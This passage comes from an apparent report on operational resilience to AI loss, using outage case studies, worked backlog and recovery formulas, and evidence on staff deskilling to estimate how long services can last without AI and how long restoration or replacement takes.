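| Substitutable | The firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort and in acceptable time | A short time to recover |
| Degradable | The service could revert to a reduced or non-AI method within its impact tolerance | A long time to survive |
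| Irreducible | There is no viable fallback | A short time to survive and probably a long time to recover |

The criticality-substitutability matrix combines the two judgements into four tiers. Critical, irreducible components go into Tier 1, which Shelby calls the danger zone, and require the board's attention and a plan for leaving the provider. Critical components of the other two classes go into Tier 2, where the firm has to rehearse its fallback. The remaining tiers hold components of low criticality. In one of Shelby's examples, a bank replaces fixed rules for spotting suspicious payments with a machine-learning model. The model is in Tier 1 if the bank has scrapped the rules, but the bank has a fallback if it still maintains them.

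The most useful part of the framework is its treatment of fallbacks that exist only in documents. Firms often name human oversight as their protection against AI failure. For Shelby it counts only if the firm employs enough people, they can still do the work without the AI, and they practise often. Otherwise the fallback is "fictional" and the component is irreducible, even if the register lists it as having a fallback. A customer-service chatbot is degradable while a staffed call centre can take over from it, but each round of job cuts at the call centre moves the chatbot closer to Tier 1. In the earlier example, the radiologists' retirements had the same effect on their department's AI.

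The classes don't account for how long anything takes. The radiology department's AI looks substitutable because another system is available in 21 days, even though the department can last only four days without one. It also looks degradable if the outage is short, because the radiologists can cope for those four days, and it is close to irreducible if all the leading models fail. The class therefore depends on the loss scenario, how long the firm can last without the component and how long replacing it takes. The firm would have to estimate both times before it could classify the component properly. Shelby acknowledges part of this problem and proposes, as future work, a score for the time and effort that a substitution takes. The framework's three worked examples are also stylised, and Shelby reports no trial of the framework at a real firm.

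For now, the register is a good starting point because it shows which pairs of service and component need an estimate. Tier 1 should come first, followed by any component whose fallback nobody has tried recently.

### What every estimate must state

The template below brings these choices together. The example is the radiology department with the untrustworthy AI.

| Field | What to state | Example (all figures invented) |
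|---|---|---|
| Service | The outcome and who receives it | Reports on scans for the hospital's patients |
| Minimum service level | The lowest tolerable output and correctness, and who decided it | Never more than 600 scans unread or wrongly reported; the medical director decided |
| Component | The layer that fails, and what else depends on it | The model behind the drafting software; other hospitals use it too |
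| Loss scenario | What is lost, how widely, with how much notice, and whether it may come back | The model spoils half of its reports, only at this hospital, without notice; the hospital will not use it again |
| Conditions | The date of the estimate, and whether demand is normal or at its peak | October 2026, normal demand |
| Moment of loss | The event or threshold that starts both clocks | The first day on which over 5 per cent of reports are wrong |
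| Time to detect | How long the loss goes unnoticed | 10 days |
| Fallback capacity | Work per day without the component, and when staff last tested it | 250 scans a day, tested in March 2026 |
| Tolerable backlog | How much undone or spoiled work can pile up | 600 scans |
| Recovery route | Restoring the same AI, switching to another system, or returning the work to people | Switching to another system, 21 days after detection |
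| Result | Both times, the margin and the daily shortfall, with a range for each | 3 days, 31 days and −28 days; 200 reports a day spoiled until detection, then 150 scans a day unread |
| Origin of each number | Measured, borrowed from another field, or assumed | Assumed throughout |

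## Estimating how long a sector can operate without AI

In the radiology department's template, the time to survive depended mainly on two invented numbers, the fallback capacity and the tolerable backlog. A real service would have to estimate both, which is harder than counting parts in stock.

Where a factory would draw on its stock, a service can let work pile up, use its staff's spare hours or overtime, or go back to the software it used before the AI, if that is still available. Staff can also set aside work that can wait for weeks without harm and deal with the rest.

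### Dividing the backlog by the shortfall

One formula combines these substitutes:

time to survive = tolerable backlog / (daily demand − fallback capacity)

The calculation for the parts firm had the same form, with stock instead of a backlog. If fallback capacity at least equals demand, no backlog builds up and the service can continue indefinitely.

Suppose an insurance claims office uses AI to help handle the 1,000 cases it receives each day (all figures are invented). Without the AI, its 80 employees can each settle 10 cases a day, or 800 in total, so the backlog grows by 200 cases a day. The office judges that claimants will start to suffer serious harm, such as missed rent or unrepaired roofs, when 4,000 cases are waiting. Its time to survive is therefore 4,000 / (1,000 − 800) = 20 days.

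That assumes people can keep up an emergency pace for 20 days. If they tire and manage only 600 cases a day after day 10, the backlog stands at 2,000 on day 10 and then grows by 400 a day, so the office lasts 15 days. When the rates change like this, the analyst has to add up the daily shortfalls until the total reaches the tolerable backlog.

Each row of the table changes one thing about the basic case.

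| Change | The pile grows by | Time to survive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 a day | 20 days |
| Staff settle only 600 cases a day after day 10 | 200 a day, then 400 | 15 days |
| 1,000 cases are already waiting when the AI stops | 200 a day | 15 days |
| With overtime, each person settles 11 cases a day | 120 a day | 33 days |
| Older software settles 100 simple cases a day | 100 a day | 40 days |
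| 150 of each day's cases can wait 60 days without harm | 50 a day, then 200 from day 61 | 65 days |

When fallback capacity is close to demand, a small change in it greatly changes the result. If each person can settle only 9 cases a day, the office can operate for 14 days. At 12 cases a day it can operate for 100 days, and at 12.5 it never falls behind. A 10% error in the tolerable backlog changes the result by only 10%. An analyst with a limited budget should therefore spend most of it on measuring how much people can do without AI.

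The tolerable backlog depends partly on the fallback capacity, though. Suppose the office set its limit at 4,000 cases because a new case would then wait five days for staff who settle 800 a day. Once they settle only 600 a day, a new case would wait almost seven days with the same backlog. To keep the wait to five days, the office would have to lower the limit to 3,000, which it would reach after 12½ days instead of 15.

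Some services can tolerate almost no backlog. A shopper at a till can't wait two days for the bank to approve a card payment. The service continues if the bank's older method of approving payments can handle the minimum volume, and otherwise fails almost at once.

To extend the formula to a sector, the analyst must decide whether its members can share work. Suppose two claims offices each receive 1,000 cases a day and can each tolerate a backlog of 4,000, but without AI the staff of one can settle 1,000 cases a day and the staff of the other only 600. If the analyst adds the offices together, they last 8,000 / (2,000 − 1,600) = 20 days. But if they cannot exchange cases, the weaker office fails after 10 days. Insurers with different policies and computer systems would probably struggle to exchange cases at short notice, so a sector's average can make many customers look much safer than they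 are.

### Asking managers and experts

The easiest way to estimate fallback capacity is to ask the manager. But the manager may overestimate it by remembering how quickly people worked before the AI arrived, when the office employed more experienced staff and they practised every day. The manager may also exaggerate it to avoid unwelcome attention from the board, since a low figure could put the AI in the danger zone of Shelby's matrix. A manager who wants to hire people may instead understate it.

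Users can overrate their dependence too. When Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in April 2023, some Italian software developers complained online that they had lost an essential part of their daily routine. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) mentions these complaints but finds no systematic fall in experienced developers' overall output in the days after the block.

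Independent experts have less to gain from a particular answer. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues (2020) needed to know which industries would stop if others closed. For *Production networks and epidemic spreading*, they had industry analysts rate each industry's inputs as critical, important or non-critical, based on whether the industry could keep producing for two months without them. A restaurant can do without consultants for two months but not without food. Earlier models often assumed that losing any input would stop production, which made the economy look far more fragile.

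Someone could ask the same question about AI for each service. The answers would make a quick first filter, but they wouldn't show how many days a service could last, because an input counts as critical whether an industry can go six hours or six weeks without it. The "important" rating is also ambiguous, so Pichler and colleagues had to test several ways of treating inputs that received it. AI would be harder to rate than other inputs because few experts have seen an industry go without it for long.

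Studies of losing satellite navigation are a closer model, because GPS also became part of many services without people noticing much. Phone networks and power grids use its signals to keep time, and ships and ambulances use them to navigate. London Economics (2017), a consultancy, estimated that a five-day loss of satellite navigation would cost the United Kingdom £5.2 billion. Researchers make such estimates by going through the sectors one at a time and asking what each would fall back on, and a study of AI needs the same inventory.

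But the total is in pounds and covers five days, a period the researchers chose, so it doesn't show how long each service could last. A million drivers who each lose a few minutes can add as much to the total as an ambulance service that collapses, though only the ambulance service has fallen below a minimum level. Researchers studying AI could conduct the same kind of interviews and ask on which day each service would fail. They could also look for safeguards like backup clocks, which keep a phone network's time accurate after it loses the satellite signal, for a limited period that engineers can measure.

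### Switching the AI off on purpose

A drill measures the fallback capacity directly. The claims office could pick 8 of its 80 people at random, take the AI away from them for a week, and give them an ordinary mix of cases. If they settle 76 cases a day, or 9.5 each, the whole office could settle 760 a day without AI, and its time to survive would be about 17 days. The other 72 people keep the AI and can make up for the delay, so the drill does claimants little harm.

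Most shortcuts in the test make the result too high. Volunteers are likely to be the people most confident working without the AI. Staff who know the date can clear their backlog beforehand, and people often work harder when they know their output is being measured. The eight can ask a colleague at the next desk to consult the AI for them. They may also all use the older software, in which case the test would not reveal that the office has only 20 licences for 80 people.

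A drill in one office also leaves AI running everywhere else. Hospitals, for example, still use their own AI to answer requests for medical records at the usual speed. If the loss scenario covers every model at once, the measured capacity is therefore an upper estimate. Drills can also underestimate capacity when people are new to working without AI and would speed up with practice, so it helps to compare the first day with the fifth.

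### The outage of 3 September 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (the maker of Grok, also called SpaceXAI) all had service problems. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three to fail at once. The times below are in Pacific Time and come mainly from the companies' status pages.

| Company | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Cause the company gave |
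|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6:23 | 9:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| xAI | About 6:30 | About 10:00 | An outage at its Memphis data centre |
| OpenAI | 7:43 | 8:17 for the first fault; 9:15 or 9:55 for the whole incident | A routing error, for the first fault |

News reports differ about when OpenAI's problems ended. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* gives 9:15, while Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) gives 9:55. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI fixed the routing error at 8:17 and later recorded another period of higher error rates.

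Each company's fault lasted about two to three and a half hours, but all three overlapped for less time. They certainly overlapped for the 34 minutes from 7:43 to 8:17. The overlap cannot have lasted much more than an hour and a half, because OpenAI's fault began late and Anthropic's was over by 9:16. During the overlap, some requests still succeeded, and the faults did not affect every model or user.

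It is not clear whether the failures had a common cause. xAI confirmed the Memphis outage and apologized to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic had agreed earlier in the year to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, one of xAI's Memphis data centres, so the Memphis outage and Claude's failure are plausibly linked. Engadget reported that Anthropic had not said whether they were. Some X users speculated that people who had lost Claude and Grok then overloaded ChatGPT, but OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's failure to a routing error. ITPro found no reported downtime that day at Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud services, and the network company Cloudflare told ITPro that Cloudflare's services were running normally.

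There is stronger evidence for at least one knock-on failure. IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports As ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini Crashed* reports that Cursor, a programming tool that uses models from several companies, blamed its problems on Grok and Claude. Having several suppliers did not fully protect Cursor on a morning when two of them failed.

*Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), an article in the Slovenian computer magazine *Monitor*, observed that the world had, surprisingly, not stopped. This suggests that most essential services could last a morning with several of the best-known AI services impaired. It is weak evidence about losing all AI, because many other models were still working, including those that organizations run on their own machines.

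### Counting outages

Longer records of outages exist, though their quality varies. Ookla, a company that measures internet performance, analysed fault reports that American users sent to the website Downdetector between January 2025 and mid-April 2026. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports that Ookla counted 6 major disruption days for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot combined in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year and 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

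Part of this apparent drop in reliability comes from how Ookla defines a disruption day. It counts one whenever a service receives more than 10 times its median daily number of reports over the whole period. Claude accounts for 39 of the 51 days, and it had received almost no reports in early 2025, before many people used it. Suppose a service has a median of 20 reports a day, so the threshold is 200. If its number of users then grows tenfold, a fault that once produced 50 reports may produce 500 and count as a major disruption, though it is no worse for each user.

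The other three services still went from at most 6 disruption days to 12, so growth in Claude's use doesn't fully explain the increase. The measure also undercounts disruptions at popular services. ChatGPT has only two of the 51 days, although it accounts for four of the five largest spikes in the data, including one of about 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025. A service that people complain about every day has a high median, so only a very large failure counts as a disruption.

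Users often cannot tell what has failed. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) points out that what looks like a broken chatbot may be a fault in the login service, the cloud provider or the network between them. The number of complaints also does not show how long an outage lasted. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT was down* followed a short outage in which reports peaked at over 1,400, against a usual level of 26. To estimate a time to survive, we need to know how many hours the AI was unavailable and how much work people failed to do, and Ookla's count includes neither.

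Wu's (2026) registry, in *AIDA*, is better suited to the first of these. It combines providers' status pages, engineering reports and other records into a list of 5,868 separate incidents from 2025 and 2026. Of these, 709 affected developers' access to the models of 17 AI companies and lasted between one and 24 hours. They total 2,586.5 hours, an average of about 3.6 hours each.

That average is a poor guide to how long the worst outages last, because Wu left out anything shorter than an hour or longer than a day. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the study dropped 18 longer disruptions, which affected administrative and compliance functions. In the 15,600 hours of the registry that Wu studied in detail, at least one of the 17 companies had an outage of between an hour and a day in 2,215 hours, about one hour in seven. Organizations therefore have almost no experience of going without AI for a week,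 although they get plenty of practice at losing one provider for a few hours.

### What people produced while the AI was down

Wu also examined what traders on the Ethereum blockchain did during these outages. These traders run automated programs that profit from small price differences between exchanges or from the order of transactions. The blockchain publicly records the release of each new program and every trade it makes.

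After an eight-hour AI outage, the number of traders' accounts that released a new program fell to 0.67 of its usual level on the same day (95 per cent confidence interval 0.49 to 0.92), then was 0.82 the next day and 0.66 the day after. On the third day after the outage it rose to 1.23, which suggests that people were finishing delayed work, although the interval of 0.90 to 1.69 also allows for no rise. Over the four days, releases were about 15 per cent below normal. Trading itself hardly changed, with the programs making 0.99 times their usual number of one common kind of trade in hours when any of the companies had an outage.

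The difference comes from how the AI is used. People use it to write the trading programs, but the finished programs run without it because they have to react within milliseconds, far too quickly to consult a language model. Such a service can keep running without its AI until someone needs to change the software. Wu notes that traders have to keep rewriting their programs as the exchanges change, so trading would probably suffer eventually, but no outage in the study lasted long enough for that to happen. A claims office that consults an AI about every case would be affected immediately, because each case needs a new decision.

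Studies have found similar drops in stock trading during AI outages. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, used ChatGPT outages to test whether investors rely on it. Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, reports that trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6 per cent lower during eight major outages between February and August 2023. He (2026), in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, compared five-minute intervals and found that trading by private investors was 5.6 per cent lower during ChatGPT outages.

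People do rely on the tool, but an exchange with 6 per cent less trading is far from failing. Cheng told Lee that fears of a market shutdown were unwarranted because large institutions could switch to competing tools. That is reasonable if only one tool fails, but on the morning of 3 September the obvious competitors were failing too.

Losing access to AI doesn't always slow people down. Wu cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) of customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months. The agents kept their faster pace even when the assistant was down, apparently because they had learned from it. In that case, using AI had raised the fallback capacity, but it can also lower it when people stop practising a skill. That loss of skill matters most for how long recovery takes.

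### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's ban lasted from 1 April 2023 until late that month, far longer than any of these outages. At least four research papers have used it as a natural experiment, but their results do not agree.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared over 8,000 developers in Italy, Austria and France who use GitHub, a website for sharing code. Among Italian developers who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of releasing a new version of a program on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days after Italy's ChatGPT ban, then returned to normal. The total number of actions they took on the site did not change significantly.

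In the 2024 version that replaced their first, Kreitmeir and Raschky studied over 36,000 developers and reached a quite different conclusion. Less experienced developers in Italy became about 10 per cent more likely to produce anything on the first two working days without ChatGPT, and the quality of their work improved. Experienced developers did slightly less routine work, such as fixing known faults. Beginners may have been losing time to wrong answers they could not recognize.

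*Beyond Code* (2025) found the reverse: the productivity of open-source developers fell significantly during the ban, then returned to earlier levels. *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, reports that financial analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts who covered the same companies.

The ban only partly cut off access to AI, which may explain some of the disagreement. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, still worked in Italy, as did Claude and Google's Bard. Internet users could also get around the block with a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, and there is some evidence that more of them did. The ban therefore resembles losing one product while others are still for sale. It also happened only four months after ChatGPT's release, when few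 organizations could have come to depend on it. At most, the studies suggest that software development in early 2023 could continue for a month without ChatGPT.

### The Microsoft outage of November 2026

A longer outage followed the September one within ten weeks, though it mainly affected email. Microsoft 365, Microsoft's office software, began to fail on 12 November 2026. Outlook India's *Microsoft Fixes Global Outage After Over 24 Hours* (2026) attributes the outage to a routine capacity upgrade that led to a cascade of server failures. Microsoft announced on 14 November that it had restored all services.

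The email outage also affected some AI services. Business Standard's *Microsoft 365 outage continues as company sees limited recovery in services* (2026) describes users who could not load Microsoft's Copilot assistant or get answers from it. OpenAI and Anthropic also reported faults in the connectors that let their AI read a customer's Microsoft email and files. A company that turned to Claude itself might have faced another disruption, since Hindustan Times' *Claude suffers two outages in one day* reports separate outages of about two and two and a half hours on 13 November. Anthropic has not blamed those outages on Microsoft.

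The outage is useful here because it lasted long enough to reveal differences between services. ABC News' *Microsoft says services fully restored after hourslong global outage* (2026) reports that British police could not receive crime reports online and used the telephone as fallback capacity, asking people to phone in urgent requests. In Manchester, a judge halted a trial and sent the jurors home because of delays. The truck maker Workhorse postponed its quarterly results by four days, according to Business Standard.

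Whether any of these services failed depends on the minimum level it had to maintain. If the court had to hold every hearing on the planned day, its time to survive was shorter than the outage. If a trial could resume a few days later without injustice, the court's backlog was still tolerable. The police lasted longer under either minimum, provided enough people were there to answer the phones.

### How much a three-hour outage can prove

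A service that keeps running through a three-hour outage has a time to survive of more than three hours, but how much more is unknown. Statisticians call this a censored observation because the outage ended before the service failed.

The problem remains however many short outages a service survives. Suppose it has survived 100 separate three-hour outages. If p is the chance that it fails within three hours, the chance of surviving all 100 is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This falls below 5 per cent once p exceeds about 3 per cent, so the analyst can be fairly confident that fewer than 3 in 100 such outages would bring the service down. But these outages don't show whether the service would last into a fourth hour, let alone a fourth day.

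An outage that brings a service down sets an upper limit on its time to survive. If a hospital's appointment desk keeps working through AI outages of 3 and 9 hours but fails during one of 26 hours, its time to survive is between 9 and 26 hours, assuming similar conditions each time. For most services that use AI, analysts have only the lower limit.

A short outage is more informative if you measure how fast the backlog grows. The claims office works eight hours a day, receives 125 cases an hour and can settle 100 an hour without the AI, so a three-hour outage should add 75 cases to the backlog. At that rate, the backlog would grow by 4,000 cases in 20 working days. But staff may behave differently than they would in a long outage if they expect the AI to return by lunchtime. If they simply wait for it, the outage adds 375 cases, and the same calculation gives only four working days.

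Chance also has a large effect over three hours. If arriving and completed cases vary at random around these averages, as independent counts would, the office could easily end up with 24 to 126 extra cases, and the estimated time to survive would range from about 62 days down to 12. With the same kind of variation, a test of ten working days without the AI would narrow the range to about 18 to 23 days. But it would end just before the staff began to tire, and would miss the drop to 600 cases a day that reduces the true figure to 15 days.

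## Estimating how long restoration or replacement takes

The claims office can last 20 days without its AI, or 15 if its staff tire, so it needs to recover within that time. It has three recovery routes: waiting for the provider to restore the same AI, switching to another system, or returning the work to people. It can start all three on the first day, and its recovery time is then that of the fastest route. But the routes may compete for the same staff, because the people who know the work best are needed both to test a new system and to train newcomers.

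For each route, the analyst lists the steps, notes which ones have to wait for others, and adds up the time taken by the longest chain of dependent steps, which project planners call the critical path. Speeding up a step outside this chain does not shorten recovery.

### Restoring the same AI

After a technical fault, the provider has to find the cause, repair it and reopen the service. The customer then has to check that the answers are as good as before. The customer can collect test cases during the repair, so only the check itself adds to the recovery time. For example, if the repair takes 10 hours, reopening takes 4 and the check takes 3, recovery takes 17 hours, even if collecting the test cases takes 6.

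Repair times vary a lot even for one product. *Microsoft's Outage Shows the Cost of One Vendor Running Everything* (It's FOSS) reports that a faulty login configuration knocked out Microsoft's email service for about 12 hours on 31 August 2026. The November outage of the same service lasted more than a day.

Engineers do not control how long an outage lasts when someone has forbidden use of the AI. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, it received a US government order to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. An executive quoted in Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks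 of dependence* said the shutdown came less than ninety minutes after the order.

The government had imposed the controls after a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier, a smaller AI that blocks suspicious requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and users regained access on 1 July.

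But customers regained access at different times. On 26 June, the government allowed some American organizations to use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic gave no date for restoring Fable 5 to customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Until 7 July, many subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5.

The restored model also behaved differently. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless coding requests, which then went to an older model, Opus 4.8. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that a benchmarking group, BridgeMind, saw the model's debugging score fall from 86.2 to 25.9. Nobody has independently verified that result, but if it is roughly right, a team that relied on Fable 5 for debugging had not recovered on 1 July.

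Users who could fall back on an older Claude model did not have to wait. Cosmic, a software vendor, says in its own account, *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, that it had automatically rerouted workflows to Opus 4.8 and would leave them there until customers switched them back. The move to Opus 4.8 probably let those customers recover long before the 18 days were up.

The case is a poor guide to losing an established model. As Gartner, a research firm, noted, Fable 5 had been live for only three days, so few organizations can have depended on it. It is a better guide to orders of this kind. Customers had no warning and could do nothing to speed up the negotiations. In its first statement, Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and promised to restore access as soon as possible, but it gave customers no time estimate to plan with.

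### Switching to another system

The radiology department needed 21 days to buy, install and test another company's system. The table breaks those days into steps (all figures are invented).

| Step | Days | Can start |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a system | 3 | At once |
| Agree the contract and get approval to share patients' data | 10 | After the choice |
| Connect the system, using dummy data | 6 | After the choice |
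| Collect old scans with known answers | 4 | At once |
| Test the system on those scans | 5 | After the contract, the connection and the collection |
| Train the radiologists | 2 | After the choice |
| Go live in stages | 3 | After the test and the training |

The steps would take 33 days if done one after another. The longest chain is choosing a system, agreeing the contract, testing and launching, which takes 3 + 10 + 5 + 3 = 21 days. Connecting the system in three days instead of six would save no time. If the hospital had chosen a system and agreed the contract in advance, the longest chain would be connecting, testing and launching, which takes 14 days.

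That is still far longer than the four days the department can last. The margin would be positive only if the hospital had already connected and tested a second system that its radiologists could already use, because replacement would then take just the three days of the launch.

The 21-day estimate also depends on the new supplier being able to start immediately. If 40 hospitals lose the same AI and the supplier can install five systems a week, the last hospital waits about eight weeks. A step may also have to wait for another sector, such as electricity supply.

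How long restoration or replacement takes also depends on which layer failed. Moving away from a cloud provider usually involves far more than changing a model, and *Most companies don't think they could leave their main cloud provider quickly* (Hale, 2026) reports widespread doubt about doing so. Staff can't use even a tested second system if they have to sign in to it through the provider that failed.

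Advance notice of a cutoff shortens the wait for a replacement. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX, which had just bought the programming tool Cursor, that it would stop supplying models to Cursor. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposed a cutoff of 12 November, giving the maximum notice the contract allowed, 76 days. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service.

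Cursor's users had several ways to prepare. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) notes that the tool supports models from Anthropic and Google, as well as some open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), developers could also keep using OpenAI's models by connecting their own accounts. But Popular AI's *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (2026) warned that several of Cursor's most convenient features work only with models that Cursor supplies, so this would have been only a partial replacement.

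OpenAI never cut Cursor off. It extended access on 12 November itself, and the companies announced a new agreement on 2 December, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), which calls Cursor by its new name, Grok Build. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that OpenAI did not explain the reversal. The case shows how much notice a customer may get, but because access continued, it does not show how long developers would have taken to adapt.

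It also generalises mainly to products that already offer a choice of models. A bank that has built its fraud checks around one model can't simply select another. The bank can't count on the law for more time either. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that Europe's cloud-switching rules protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those whose provider drops them.

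Planned retirements give more warning. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the retirement of these models on 11 June, six months ahead. OpenAI does not reroute requests automatically, and versions that customers adapted with their own data stop working on the same day. Most programs need only a new model name, but some settings that worked with GPT-5 cause errors in its replacement.

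The next table applies these notice periods to a hypothetical bank that needs 120 days to replace a model and starts work as soon as it receives notice.

| Event in 2026 | Notice | Time from loss to replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension of Fable 5 | None | 120 days |
| OpenAI's proposed cutoff for Cursor | 76 days | 44 days |
| Retirement of GPT-5 | 183 days | None |

In the Fable 5 row, waiting for the original would have been quicker than replacing it, though the bank could not have known that in June. Advance notice helps only if someone acts on it, so a bank that discovered the GPT-5 retirement ten days before the shutdown would still go 110 days without a replacement.

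### Returning the work to people

When the AI is gone and no other system is available, the office has to recruit people, train them, give them access to the files and supervise their first cases. It can write instructions and set up accounts while it recruits. Training usually takes longest because only people who can already do the work can teach it.

Suppose each competent worker can train one newcomer in a 14-day round without settling fewer cases, and that newcomers are then fully competent. The number of competent workers can double every round:

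rounds needed = log₂(staff needed / staff remaining), rounded up to a whole number

Without AI, the claims office needs 100 people to settle its 1,000 cases a day. The number of staff can double in each 14-day round, so an office with 80 people left can reach 100 in one round. With 30 left, it can have 60 after one round and 120 after two, so it needs 28 days. With 10 left, it needs 56 days. With nobody left, the formula gives no result.

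Losing staff also shortens the time to survive. Thirty people settle 300 cases a day, so the backlog grows by 700 a day and reaches the limit of 4,000 in under six days. The margin falls from 6 days (20 − 14) with 80 people to about −22 days with 30.

The table relaxes the assumptions one at a time.

| Change | 80 people remain | 30 people remain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 days | 28 days |
| Newcomers cannot train others | 14 days | 42 days |
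| A quarter of newcomers drop out | 14 days | 42 days |
| Only 10 recruits are available per round | 28 days | 98 days |
| Each round takes 60 days | 60 days | 120 days |

A shortage of recruits makes the smaller office's recovery three and a half times as long, and such a shortage is likely if every insurer loses its AI at once. The length of a round depends on the work. Two weeks may be enough to train someone to handle simple claims, but training a radiologist takes much longer than 60 days. An office can also recover faster than the table suggests. If 20 former employees agree to return and need a three-day refresher, the office with 80 people recovers in three days.

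The assumption that trainers lose no output is probably the least realistic. If 20 of the 80 workers train newcomers and settle only half their usual number of cases, the office settles 700 cases a day and the backlog grows by 300 a day. The time to survive drops from 20 days to just over 13. Training still takes 14 days, so the office fails shortly before the newcomers are ready. An analyst who estimated the two times separately would have reported a margin of six days.

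Even with enough people, an office still needs time to clear its backlog. In the office that starts with 30 people, 15,400 cases have piled up by day 28. If it trains the full 120 people, they can reduce the backlog by 200 cases a day and need another 57 days to bring it back to 4,000. An estimate should state this catch-up time alongside the time to recover.

*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) argues that organizations wrongly expect their old abilities to return once they remove an AI. Staff may have left or lost confidence, procedures may still assume that the AI's scores exist, and its mistakes may remain in the records. The paper is conceptual and gives no recovery times, but one of its cases suggests how long an AI's mistakes can take to correct. Until 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm in a system that wrongly accused about 26,000 families of childcare-benefit fraud.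 In 2021, fewer than half of the recognized victims had received compensation.

### How much skill people lose

The training calculation counts competent workers, so it matters whether people who have worked with AI for years are still competent without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to AI in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths. It compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

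The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. The drop is 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth of the original rate.

The study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have missed more because they were busier. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of the examinations with AI, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before, which suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed.

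The researchers also did not test how quickly the doctors would improve after a few weeks without AI, which we would need to know to estimate recovery time. The study supports assuming, as a precaution, that skill falls by about a fifth, but that rate should not be applied to other jobs as a finding. If the 80 claims workers were a fifth slower than expected, the office would last 11 days instead of 20 and would need 125 people instead of 100. It could still reach that number in one 14-day round, so its margin would be about −3 days.

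*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) collects evidence from other fields, including an experiment by Bastani and colleagues. Students who had practised with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17 per cent lower in exams without it than students who had never had it. Those who received hints instead of answers showed no such drop. The first group may have failed to learn the material rather than forgotten it, so the result is more relevant to newcomers who train with an AI than to experienced staff.

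Skills also fade unevenly. Park and colleagues cite research on airline pilots who had kept most of their manual control skills but had lost some of their ability to track the aircraft's situation. A recovery plan should therefore test each part of the job.

Asking staff whether they feel ready is a weak substitute for testing them. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed between 21 and 36 students and staff at a German institute in each of three waves. On the hardest mathematical problem, participants' confidence in their answers exceeded their accuracy by 34.6 percentage points. The study had no control group and did not measure lost skill, so it can't show that AI caused the overconfidence.

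### A model in which lost skill barely returns

Park and colleagues also built a mathematical model of how skill and reliance on AI affect each other. In it, H is people's capability, D is the share of work they delegate to AI, and K is the AI's capability, each between 0 and 1:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δ(1 − D)D²

In the first equation, people gain skill at a rate α, but only on work they still do themselves (1 − D), and they learn faster if they already have some skill. The small number ε lets people with no skill start learning again. People forget at a rate β as they delegate. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are, with strength γ, and when others delegate, with strength δ. Better AI leads to more delegation, which reduces people's skill and makes delegating more attractive.

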